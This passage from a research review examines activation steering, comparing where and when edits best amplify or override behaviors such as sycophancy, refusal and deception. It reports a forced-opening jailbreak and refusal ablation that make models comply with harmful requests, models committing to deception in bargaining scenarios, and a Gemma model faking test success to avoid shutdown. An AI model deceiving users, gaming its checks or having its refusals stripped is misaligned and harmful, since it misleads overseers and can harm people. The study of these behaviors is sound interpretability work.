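Other researchers have looked for sites more specific than a layer. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) traces control over persona to attention heads, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) does the same for sycophancy. Finding heads that control a trait doesn't establish whether the best heads for raising it are also the best for lowering it.

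Adding a fixed vector to an attention head's output is equivalent to adding some vector to the residual stream after that layer's attention step. Rescaling the head is different because it can strengthen a trait the head already expresses but can't introduce one where the head contributes nothing. Experimenters would therefore have to use the same operation for amplifying and overriding before concluding that the two need different heads.

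### Sycophancy in both directions

Yang and colleagues steered three models towards and away from sycophancy by adding a vector at every token position of one layer. Steering strength ranged from −3 to +3, in units of how much activations vary along the vector at that layer, so these strengths aren't doses in the sense used above. In the first test, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two answers. Without steering, the models assigned a probability of about 80% to the answer that matched the user's views, so adding the vector should amplify their usual choice and subtracting it should work against it.

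The table gives the best layer for each direction, with the largest change in log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 16 (+0.19) | 15 (−1.33) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 or 26 (+0.09) | 13 (−0.76) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 28 (+0.21) | 12 (−0.93) |

In two of the models, the best layer for overriding seems to be 12 to 16 layers earlier than the best one for amplifying, as the hypothesis suggests. But Yang and colleagues found that much of this gap comes from the answer format. In SmolLM3, steering at layer 15 made the model strongly favor one of the two answer letters, regardless of which answer was sycophantic. Adding the vector at full strength there also reduced the sycophancy score, by 1.00.

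A push towards either letter can lower the average probability of the sycophantic answer because the models start near the top of the scale. Suppose the sycophantic answer is A on one question and B on another, and has log-odds of +1.5 on both, a probability of 82%. A push of 3.5 in log-odds towards A raises the first probability to 99% and lowers the second to 12%. The average falls to 56%, a drop of about 1.3 in log-odds, although the model is no less willing to agree with the user. A push towards B gives the same result.

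When Yang and colleagues steered only the model's turn, the effects in SmolLM3 shrank to −0.11 and +0.06. The explanation fits Tülu 3 less well, because steering hardly changed its average preference between the letters, so some of its asymmetry may be real. The results don't reliably show which layers are best for adding the vector, because random vectors at layer 15 changed the log-odds by up to 0.22, about as much as the largest increases in the table.

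The second test does not use the letters. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 20 prompts in which a user asks the model to endorse a dubious belief or plan, such as proposing marriage during a friend's wedding vows. A judge scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The unsteered models scored between 21.5 and 27.2, so they pushed back by default. Adding the vector now works against this default, and subtracting the vector strengthens it.

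The table gives the largest change in the intended direction at each layer. The first number in each cell is for steering against the default and the second is for steering with it.

| Layer | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 2.8 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| 12 | −1.5 / −1.0 | −1.5 / 4.5 | 20.2 / 6.8 |
| 15 | 26.5 / 8.2 | 7.2 / 10.5 | 27.0 / 8.5 |
| 18 | 17.5 / 8.5 | 0.8 / 9.2 | 5.8 / 4.8 |
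| 21 | 12.0 / 7.0 | −0.5 / 6.5 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| 27 | 5.8 / 8.0 | −2.2 / 3.2 | 1.5 / 2.0 |

Layer 15 was the best place to steer in both directions for all three models, apart from a 0.3-point difference in SmolLM3. Steering at layer 6 had little effect in either direction, so steering earlier did not make the default easier to override.

After layer 15, however, steering against the default lost its effect faster than steering with it. By layer 21, steering against the default kept 45% of its peak effect in SmolLM3, 9% in Tülu 3 and none in OLMo 3, while steering with it kept between 59% and 82%. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. Both directions used the same vectors, range of strengths and positions.

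The evidence is still weak. With only 20 prompts, random vectors changed the average score by up to 7 points at layer 15, and most effects of steering with the default at late layers are no larger. Each figure is also the best of three strengths, which makes large chance results more likely. The scores also had little room to fall, so if a weak push is enough to bring sycophancy close to its minimum, the effect will look steady across layers even as the push weakens. More prompts and a measure of the margin would show whether the difference is real.

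Yang and colleagues also spread the steering across every layer. The table compares steering at layer 15 alone with the all-layer version that gives each layer equal weight relative to its activations.

| Model | Against the default, layer 15 | Against, all layers | With the default, layer 15 | With, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 49.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 13.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 34.5 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
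| Tülu 3 8B | 48.5 | 61.8 | 13.8 | 13.0 |

Steering at all layers made two of the models sycophantic on average, which steering at a single layer never did. This supports the idea that overriding a behavior benefits from steering at more layers. But edits at successive layers compound, so the gain could also come from stronger steering overall. Steering at all layers damaged the text more when it amplified the default behavior than when it opposed it. Coherence fell to 76 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and about 87 in the other two models, compared with about 90 in all three when steering opposed the default.

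## Early and late interventions within a response

A language model takes its own output as input, so an edit early in a response can affect everything that follows. In several experiments, overriding a behavior worked best near the start of a response, much as the hypothesis predicts that overriding works best in early layers. But the best moment depends on when in the response the behavior becomes fixed, and none of these experiments was designed to test amplification at the same positions. They therefore can't show that overriding has to come earlier than amplifying.

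### How an opening affects the rest of a response

Once a response starts by agreeing to a request, further agreement becomes more likely, because the model continues from what it has already written. As an invented example, suppose a model prefers answering to refusing by a margin of 1 at the first token, and each token of the answer adds 0.5 to this margin. A push of 3 against answering flips the choice at any of the first four tokens but not later, whereas a push of 3 towards answering strengthens the preference at every token. A larger push against answering would still work later, but at the eleventh token it would have to exceed 6. An override that works only early in a response may therefore be too weak to work later.

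An edit can also affect later tokens through attention, without changing any words. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) argues that steering can often stop once the response is going in the intended direction, but leaves open whether the written tokens or a lasting internal state sustains the effect. An experimenter could find out by giving an unsteered model the same tokens.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B toward step-by-step reasoning on math problems that the model would otherwise answer directly. Steering with one feature lost most of its effect if it came after the first token, while the effect of steering with ten features weakened more gradually. However, some direct answers are only about three tokens long, so a late intervention may come after the answer is complete.

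Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2 models towards step-by-step reasoning with a coefficient that fades over time:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}.$$

Here $t$ counts the generated tokens from zero, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the steering fades. With $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, a starting coefficient of 600 falls to 75 at the second token and to about 1 at the eighth. Fading steering produced step-by-step solutions, while constant steering often made the model repeat a single word. Steering that continues late into a response can therefore fail because there is too much of it.

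Steering sometimes works better later in a response than at its start. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), changing the tense and aspect of verbs works best just before the model writes the verb. Steering later than that, or for longer, can change the topic or degrade the text.

### Bringing back a refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared early and late edits using a known attack that makes a response begin as if the model had agreed to the request. Qwen2.5-1.5B normally refused every harmful request in the test but only 3% under the attack, so restoring refusal then means overriding what the model would otherwise do.

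At layer 12, Kwon added a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The edits covered different parts of a window made up of the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. At a strength of 1, the added vector is about as long as a typical activation in that layer.

| Positions edited | Strength at each position | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
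| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| First token of the response only | 1 | 9% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other position | 1 | 1% |
| Every other position | 2 | 48% |

The position of an edit matters even when its total strength is the same. Editing the second half of the window at double strength restored far fewer refusals than editing the whole window at normal strength. The strength at each position matters too, since spreading the first half's total strength over the whole window restored no refusals.

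The forced opening accounts for much of the advantage of editing early. In a follow-up with 60 requests, editing only the generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals. Editing the forced opening and the first generated token restored 10%, and extending the edit through the first half of the window restored 57%. The edit apparently has to cover both the opening and several of the tokens after it, like the AND arrangements described earlier. A fairer test of timing would always edit the opening and vary only which generated tokens to edit.

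The window is also short. Its second half starts at about the eighth generated token, which leaves the model around 11 tokens to break off and write a recognizable refusal. A late intervention might look more effective in a longer response.

Some of the restored refusals came from disturbing the model rather than from the harm direction. In a separate test at layer 12, Kwon restored 48% of refusals with the harm direction and an average of 14% with 24 random directions of the same length, which ranged from 0% to 60%. Replacing the entire state at the start of the response restored at least 97%, even when the new state was an average from harmless requests. The model seems to refuse by default once the edit disrupts the forced opening.

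A vector based on the model's own refusals worked better. Kwon averaged the early response states over normal refusals, then subtracted the same average over attacked runs. Adding this difference over the first half of the response restored 74% of refusals on new requests, and adding it over the whole response restored 78%. A random vector of the same length restored none, so disruption can't explain this result.

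### Ordinary conditioning on earlier text

The attack might suppress a refusal mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the text it was given. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the forced opening, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. The refusal rate was 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention to the opening only later in the response.

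Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening reduced the share of responses with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop. These results suggest that ordinary conditioning on earlier text is the main explanation.

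Safety training still affects what replaces the answer. When the block made compliant tokens less likely, about 24% of the lost probability went to refusal tokens in the safety-trained model and 3% in the base model.

Openings that commit the model more strongly are harder to reverse. Pushing equally hard over the first third of the window in both cases, Kwon restored 86% of refusals after a very short opening and 12% after a longer, more committal one. We would expect this from the invented numbers above, because the override has a larger margin to overcome after the longer opening.

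### The sentence where a model commits to deception

An experimenter knows where the model starts to go wrong when the opening is forced, but has to find that point in a long chain of reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) found it for four reasoning models in five situations where a model could gain by deceiving, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They never told the models to deceive.

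For selected sentences $k$ in a reasoning trace, they kept the text up to that sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share $\hat{p}(k)$ that ended in deception. The model commits to deception at a sentence if

$$\hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1) > 0.3.$$

This is commitment in time, whereas commitment depth concerns the layers of a single forward pass.

Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive traces contained a commitment sentence. On average, the first one came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, much later than the window in Kwon's experiment. The remaining traces may have become deceptive gradually. For example, seven sentences that each add 0.1 raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.9 without any of them counting as a commitment. An experimenter therefore often has no single sentence to target.

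When a response contained a deceptive sentence, Merrill and Srivastava sampled an honest continuation from the point where that sentence began. They then patched the deceptive sentence by copying in the outputs of selected attention heads from the honest continuation. They used the card game to select the heads, which made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. Patching these heads lowered the typical probability of a token in the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75% in the card game and by 31% to 77% in the other situations. Patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

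These reductions compound over a sentence. If every token becomes half as likely, a 20-token sentence becomes about a million times less likely. But the model could still deceive in different words, so the drop in that sentence's probability can greatly exaggerate the effect on behavior.

Steering provides a more direct test. In one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Merrill and Srivastava started from points just before a commitment and steered the same heads towards honesty for 50 tokens. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They note that the model could commit to deception again after the steering stopped.

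The rest of the input may determine whether a brief override lasts. In Kwon's experiment, the harmful request remained in the prompt and gave the model a reason to keep refusing. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiment, the incentive to deceive remained and could lead the model back to deception. They did not apply the same steering elsewhere in the reasoning, so we don't know whether just before the commitment is the best place for it.

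### Refusal within a chain of thought

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* uses similar resampling to find the point in a model's reasoning that determines whether it refuses. The researchers chose prompts that the same model could either refuse or comply with, depending on its chain of thought. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one request, the model refused in all 15 continuations of one opening sentence and complied almost fully in all 15 continuations of another with nearly the same meaning. These sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

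GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually than the Llama model, so an override in the first sentence might be enough for Llama but not for GPT-OSS-20B. The models differ in size as well as training, so it is unclear why they differed in this way. The difference may also not extend to typical requests, because the researchers selected prompts where the reasoning decided the outcome.

They also compared two refusal directions, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought. The table shows the refusal rate on a broad set of 487 prompts, followed by compliance scores from 0 to 1 on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

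| Model | Refusals, no ablation | Refusals, chain-of-thought / end-of-prompt direction | Compliance, chain-of-thought / end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% / 10.1% | 0.89 / 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% / 4.1% | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% / 8.5% | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% / 7.0% | 0.52 / 0.56 |

Neither direction was consistently better. The chain-of-thought direction left fewer refusals on the broad set in every model, but on the prompts that all models normally refuse, the end-of-prompt direction produced more compliance in three of the four models. The GPT-OSS-20B result is especially uncertain. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction kept that model from finishing about 40% of its responses to those prompts, and unfinished responses scored zero.

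These results do not show when to intervene, because the researchers ablated both directions at every token position. They varied only where they measured the direction, and the chain-of-thought directions also came from later layers. Ablating the same direction only in the prompt and then only in the chain of thought would test timing.

### Recovering from steering mid-response

A model sometimes resists an override by correcting its own text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked models practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting a feature for an unrelated topic at every generated token. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering.

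Llama-3.3-70B occasionally wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again, even though the steering continued. In the probability example, it first described standing, sitting and lying positions, then restarted and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

Such recoveries are rare. The model openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and gave a better answer after restarting in 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of responses, and no model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. These figures don't include recoveries in which a response drifts back to the topic without an explicit restart.

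This recovery takes many tokens, whereas self-repair happens within a single forward pass, and the model's own text helps trigger the recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic beginnings of steered responses, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of the restarts helped. The off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

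The model's ability to stay on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues found that steered text scored an average of 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. They conclude that on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. However, they chose episodes in which the correction had succeeded, which could inflate the score of 54.5.

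Internal features also contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between responses that matched their questions and responses that didn't. Ablating them during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of about 25%, while ablating random features with similar activity slightly increased it. About half of the 26 features were no more active on mismatched responses, so the set isn't simply a group of detectors for off-topic text.

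The layer may also affect how often a model recovers. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, partly because recoveries were clearer there than at layer 50. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to correct it. If so, overriding at an early layer could lead to more resistance, contrary to the hypothesis. However, they chose the layer after seeing these results and didn't systematically compare layers.

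### Testing amplification at the same positions

McKenzie and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid amplifying an existing behavior. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers, because boosting one of these could have kept the model on topic.

Merrill and Srivastava patched and steered only at sentences where a model commits to deception. They also found sentences where a model commits to honesty, which appeared in 21% to 71% of honest traces. They could use these existing traces to test amplification, because steering towards honesty at those sentences would strengthen what the model was already likely to do.

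*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) has the closest design. It uses steering to suppress toxicity and to elicit fear or sadness, and compares different choices of which tokens to steer while keeping the layer and the strength at each token fixed for each model and target. Eliciting fear from a neutral prompt is an override, and so is suppressing toxicity in a response that would otherwise be toxic. But suppressing toxicity in a response that would have been harmless amplifies the model's existing tendency. One could compare amplifying and overriding at the same positions by sorting the responses according to what the model writes without steering.

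Kwon's setup would also work. Under the attack, adding the harm direction opposes compliance, so subtracting it at the same positions should strengthen compliance. Since the model already complies with 97% of requests, the experimenter would have to measure the change in margin.

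## Choosing where to suppress unwanted behavior

Suppressing a behavior means overriding it on the inputs that would normally produce it. Removing a behavior is often easy, and even random edits can do it. Getting the model to do something specific instead is harder and seems to depend heavily on which direction or features the developer edits. The evidence so far doesn't point to one best layer for suppression, so developers have to search for a site in each case.

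### Removing an answer and replacing it

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured removal and replacement separately in Gemma-2-2B. They started from attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to one output, and grouped the features by concept. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group represents Texas and another promotes the word "Austin". To swap in a different state's capital, they suppressed the groups for the original city, state and capital, and amplified the matching groups from the other state's graph. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

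The table compares these edits with edits to random features, matched in number and layer.

| Task | Original answer gone, chosen features | Intended answer appears, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | Intended answer appears, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
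| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

In at least 61% of state-capital cases, the original answer disappeared but the intended one did not appear. In the other three tasks, random features removed the original answer more often than the chosen features did. A behavior's disappearance is therefore poor evidence that an experimenter has found the right site. Birardi and Paulo explain that enough disruption will remove an answer, but installing one requires features that encode it.

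These figures don't measure suppression alone, because every edit also amplified other features by a factor of 20. Amplification that strong can garble the text, which would also make the original answer disappear. In a search for better strengths, most successes came at a factor of around 2.4 or 6.9. With the best strength and combination of groups for each case, the intended answer appeared in 72.8% of cases for capitals, 77.8% for authors, 41.7% for founders and 18.9% for painters.

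Editing only the features for what the prompt mentions, such as the city, produced the intended answer in 4.8% of cases on average, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate step (the state) and 24.7% for the answer itself. In the task about authors, editing the features for the book and the author worked in 66.7% of cases, but also editing those for the character named in the prompt cut this to about 6%. Editing the model's representation of the input is therefore not always a better way to override an answer. However, these results don't isolate the effect of depth, because each group can contain features from many layers.

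### Subtracting, deleting and clamping

A developer who has a direction for an unwanted trait can subtract it, delete it or clamp the activation along it to a range. Suppose this activation is 8 in a reply that shows the trait, 2 in an ordinary reply and −1 in a reply that shows the opposite.

| Edit | Trait present (8) | Ordinary reply (2) | Opposite trait (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 6 | 2 | −4 | −7 |
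| Delete the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to at most 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Subtraction brings the first reply back to normal but pushes the other two far from where they started. Deletion sets all three to zero, which may not be a neutral value. The clamp changes only the first reply. It works like the cap that holds a model near its default assistant persona.

But a clamp can't push an activation beyond its normal range, and some overrides need that, such as reversing the true-or-false verdicts in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. A clamp would be too weak for these overrides at any layer.

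Another option is to steer several layers, since some directions fade unless the experimenter adds them repeatedly. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a method that learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. In Gemma-2-2B, steering every layer raised the expression of a target concept by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.07 on a similar scale. Steering only layer 20 raised expression less, by 0.78, and lowered fluency more, by 0.38.

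This supports the idea that overriding a behavior works better when the intervention edits many layers, because a reply would rarely express these concepts without steering. But the experiment added concepts rather than suppressing them, and the version that edits all layers can learn more than the single-layer version. Layer 20 is also about three quarters of the way through this 26-layer model, so a single edit at an earlier layer might have done better.

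### Telling the model not to do it

The simplest way to suppress a behavior is to tell the model in the prompt to avoid it. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on eleven measures of side effects covering language quality, general ability and safety. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more damage on average. Stronger steering generally caused more damage, although weak steering sometimes improved a measure.

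Prompting is less dependable for suppression, because a prohibition often has to name what it prohibits. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. Stronger defaults are also harder to override with steering.

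Baseline probability doesn't fully explain why the model sometimes fails to suppress a word. Among the questions with a strong default, the forbidden word started at about 93% probability where the model complied and 94% where it failed. The instruction cut these to 22% and 86%, though some of this gap follows from sorting the cases by outcome. The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so naming a forbidden word sometimes backfires, but most failures have another cause.

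Successful and failed attempts to suppress the forbidden word differed only in layers 22 to 27 of this 28-layer model. To test whether these layers carry the instruction's effect, Rana copied the state at the last position from a run without the instruction into a run with it. This had almost no effect through layer 17, but at the last two layers it raised the forbidden word's probability by 24 to 38 percentage points in cases where the model had complied.

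The late effect shows that an override can take effect in the last fifth of a network when the instruction is in the model's input from the start. It does not mean that a developer should suppress a word late, because patches at the last position often work only late in a network, as they did in the prompt-injection experiments.

### Preventing a trait during training

Preventative steering reduces how much of an unwanted trait a model learns. The developer adds the trait's vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach the trait, then removes it before deployment. As a made-up example, suppose fitting the data requires a trait level of 10 and the vector supplies 7. The weights then only have to change enough to supply the remaining 3. The deployed model needs no edit, but the developer still has to choose the layer at which to add the vector during training.

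In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues audited this method in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trained models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering. Its last column shows how often attacks from the HarmBench benchmark got harmful content from the models trained on hallucination data, first without steering and then with it.

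| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented each trait. The usual checks showed little sign of side effects, as coherence stayed level or rose slightly and scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 points as steering strength varied. But steering against hallucination greatly changed how the models handled harmful requests.

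Steering improved safety here, perhaps because it undid some of the harm from training. Attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data itself seems to weaken refusal. Most of the safety improvement came at low steering strengths, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. Scores that close to the maximum can fail to reflect a weaker tendency to hallucinate, so steering may have reduced that tendency more than the scores show.

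Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects on safety. In Llama, the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen model, the rate stayed at 48%, but compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, which a developer using only the first benchmark would have missed.

Subtracting the vector at inference looks much better in the same audit. It kept both traits below 6% in every model, and coherence stayed above 89% except for Llama on hallucination, where it fell to 40%. But Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which scored only 4% to 34% before subtraction. Subtraction therefore largely amplified their default of not showing the trait, whereas in the fine-tuned models it would have overridden the default. So we can't tell from the two sets of results which method suppresses a trait better,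 and each set comes from a single run per setting.

### Steering advice against the model's own opinion

Some unwanted behaviors are harder to notice, such as a model nudging users towards its own opinions. In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues studied this with 220 questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side, then presented it with a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through.

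In three open-weight models, they took the difference between the average activation when the model agreed with the user's side and when it disagreed. They edited two layers at every token,

$$h' = h - y\,k\,\Delta\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ points from disagreement to agreement and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two averages along it. The sign $y$ is +1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, so the push always opposes the model's own opinion. The number $k$ is the dose.

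To choose the layers, they deleted the direction at each candidate layer and measured how much harder it became to read the model's agreement from later layers. They picked the two layers where deleting it had the largest effect and deleting a random direction changed almost nothing. This tests whether later layers depend on the direction without measuring the behavior they want to change, so the choice can't favor steering toward agreement or away from it.

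Two of the three models reversed their advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive values favor the model's own side, Qwen3.8-27B went from +1.29 to −1.76 at a dose of 3. That is too strong for a developer who wants neutral advice, since the model now argued against its own opinion. Half the dose brought the advice close to neutral. It also reduced Ministral 14B's share of garbled replies from about half to 4%.

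Deleting the direction left the advice unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores its opinion in several places, but the edit may have been too weak. If zero lies midway between agreement and disagreement, deletion is equivalent to a dose of about $k = 0.5$, a sixth of the full dose. Testing $k = 0.5$ would help distinguish these explanations.

They also steered the models when a user asked for the strongest argument for the side the model opposes. The arguments barely changed, so they conclude that the models don't use their own opinion in this task. However, the steering amplified agreement with the requested side, which had almost no room to increase because the models already argued that side at nearly full strength. Pushing towards disagreement would show whether the direction matters here.

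### Cheating on a coding task

A LessWrong post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, describes a cruder case. Gemma-2-2B had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again, but it could fake success by changing a setting. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of 50 runs. Steering it towards calm and confidence at layer 17 of 26 raised the rate to 44%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 4%.

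The same vectors behaved differently when the shortcut was to copy a stored answer. Steering towards calm and confidence reduced the cheating rate from 46% to 8%, and steering away from them reduced it to 0%. Strong steering in any direction may disrupt this kind of cheating. A developer who steered in only one of these directions would have wrongly concluded that the vectors could control the cheating.

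The experimenter also trained a probe to tell cheating responses from honest ones and subtracted its direction during generation. In five of six tests, cheating changed by no more than 10 points. The choice of direction explains this better than the post's explanation, a difference between adding and subtracting. That explanation seems unlikely because subtracting another direction, which separates authorized from unauthorized actions, lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions.

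This is weak evidence. Two language-model judges agreed only moderately on which responses were cheating, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

### Directions that work backwards

A vector can detect a behavior well and still steer it the wrong way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of attention heads in three models. In Qwen2.5-14B, one vector separated wealth-seeking answers from others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 where 0.5 is chance. Yet adding it made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

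Copy-suppression heads show how this could happen, since strengthening their output would suppress the word that activates them. But Torop and colleagues don't establish that the heads they studied work this way.

Their method for finding inverted vectors doesn't need any generated text. They steer one head with coefficient $\alpha$ and record how the output $a$ of a later head moves along that head's own direction $\mu$ for the same concept:

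$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_\alpha - a)\cdot\mu\big]}{\mathrm{SD}(a\cdot\mu)}.$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the later head's output under steering, and the denominator is how much its projection normally varies between questions. If $\kappa_\alpha$, averaged over many later heads, falls as $\alpha$ rises, the vector is probably inverted. In a set of 90 vectors, half of them inverted, this test classified 82% correctly.

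Torop and colleagues searched for clear examples, so these numbers don't measure how common inverted vectors are. But when they used this check to correct the signs in an established method that steers many heads at once, the results improved in 27 of 30 experiments. Some of the steered heads had evidently been counteracting the others.

A developer can easily mistake an inverted vector for a bad site. If subtracting the vector increases the unwanted behavior, they may move to another layer when changing the vector's sign would have been enough.

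The best layer can also depend on how the prompts are worded. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) reworded prompts to make steering fail and found that the layer ranked best by an automatic score often changed, sometimes by many layers. A layer that works for several wordings, and whose neighboring layers also work, is a safer choice than one that scores highest on a single set of prompts.

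### A worked example

Suppose a 40-layer model answers customers of an online shop and tends to promise refunds without checking the order. The developer wants it to offer to check first. The numbers in this example are invented.

The developer first measures the model's behavior without an edit and finds that it promises a refund on 70% of requests. The developer then measures the margin for promising over checking at the point where the two kinds of reply diverge, and selects two groups of prompts, in several wordings. The margin is about +2 in one group, so the model would promise, and about −2 in the other, so it would check. These margins correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12% for promising, which leaves room for an edit to raise or lower either one.

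The developer next measures the commitment depth by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether the customer has worn the shoes, and copying the activations for that detail from one prompt into the other. The patch has to cover every position that may hold a copy of the detail. If patching after layer 24 no longer affects the margin, the developer has to edit this evidence at layer 24 or earlier. An edit along the direction for promising or checking may still work in later layers.

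The developer then builds a vector from pairs of replies to the same request, one that promises and one that checks, and tests it at several layers with positive and negative doses of several sizes. The developer should also report each dose as a share of the typical activation length at that layer, and test random vectors of the same length as a control. The table shows the results for the prompts with a margin of +2. The values in the fourth column are based on the assumption that the response to a negative dose stays linear.

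| Layer | Change in margin at −1 | Change in margin at +1 | Negative dose needed to flip the choice | Largest dose with fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| 18 | −1.6 | +1.6 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 26 | −0.8 | +1.4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 34 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

Layer 18 is the best site for both strengthening and overriding the promise. At layers 26 and 34, the developer can still strengthen the promise but can't flip it before the text breaks down. This supports the hypothesis because doses of +1 and −1 changed the margin by unequal amounts. If +1 at layer 34 had also moved the margin by only 0.3, a low gain at that layer would have been enough to explain the failed override.

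The prompts with a margin of −2 provide a further test, because pushing the model towards checking here amplifies what it would do anyway. If the push is weak at layer 34 on these prompts too, the model is hard to move towards checking at that depth, whether or not the push overrides its existing behavior.

At layer 18, a dose of −1.5 should lower the margin from +2 to about −0.4. The developer trains a new probe at each later layer to check whether the shift persists. If it fades and the choice doesn't change, the developer can spread the same total dose over layers 16 to 20. An improvement would suggest that the override needed wider coverage. If the improvement appears only with a larger total dose, the increase in dose alone could explain it.

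The edit may affect full replies differently from the first few words. Suppose it cuts the share of replies that make promises from 70% to 10%, but raises the share that offer to check only from 30% to 45%. The remaining 45% do neither, so the edit has mostly removed the promises without replacing them with offers to check. The developer should also read each reply to the end, since models sometimes return towards their original behavior while the steering is still on.

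Finally, the developer tests requests where the customer is owed a refund, unrelated tasks, and harmful requests from more than one safety benchmark. The developer should also compare steering with a plain instruction to check the order before promising anything. If the instruction works as well and does less damage, there is no reason to steer.
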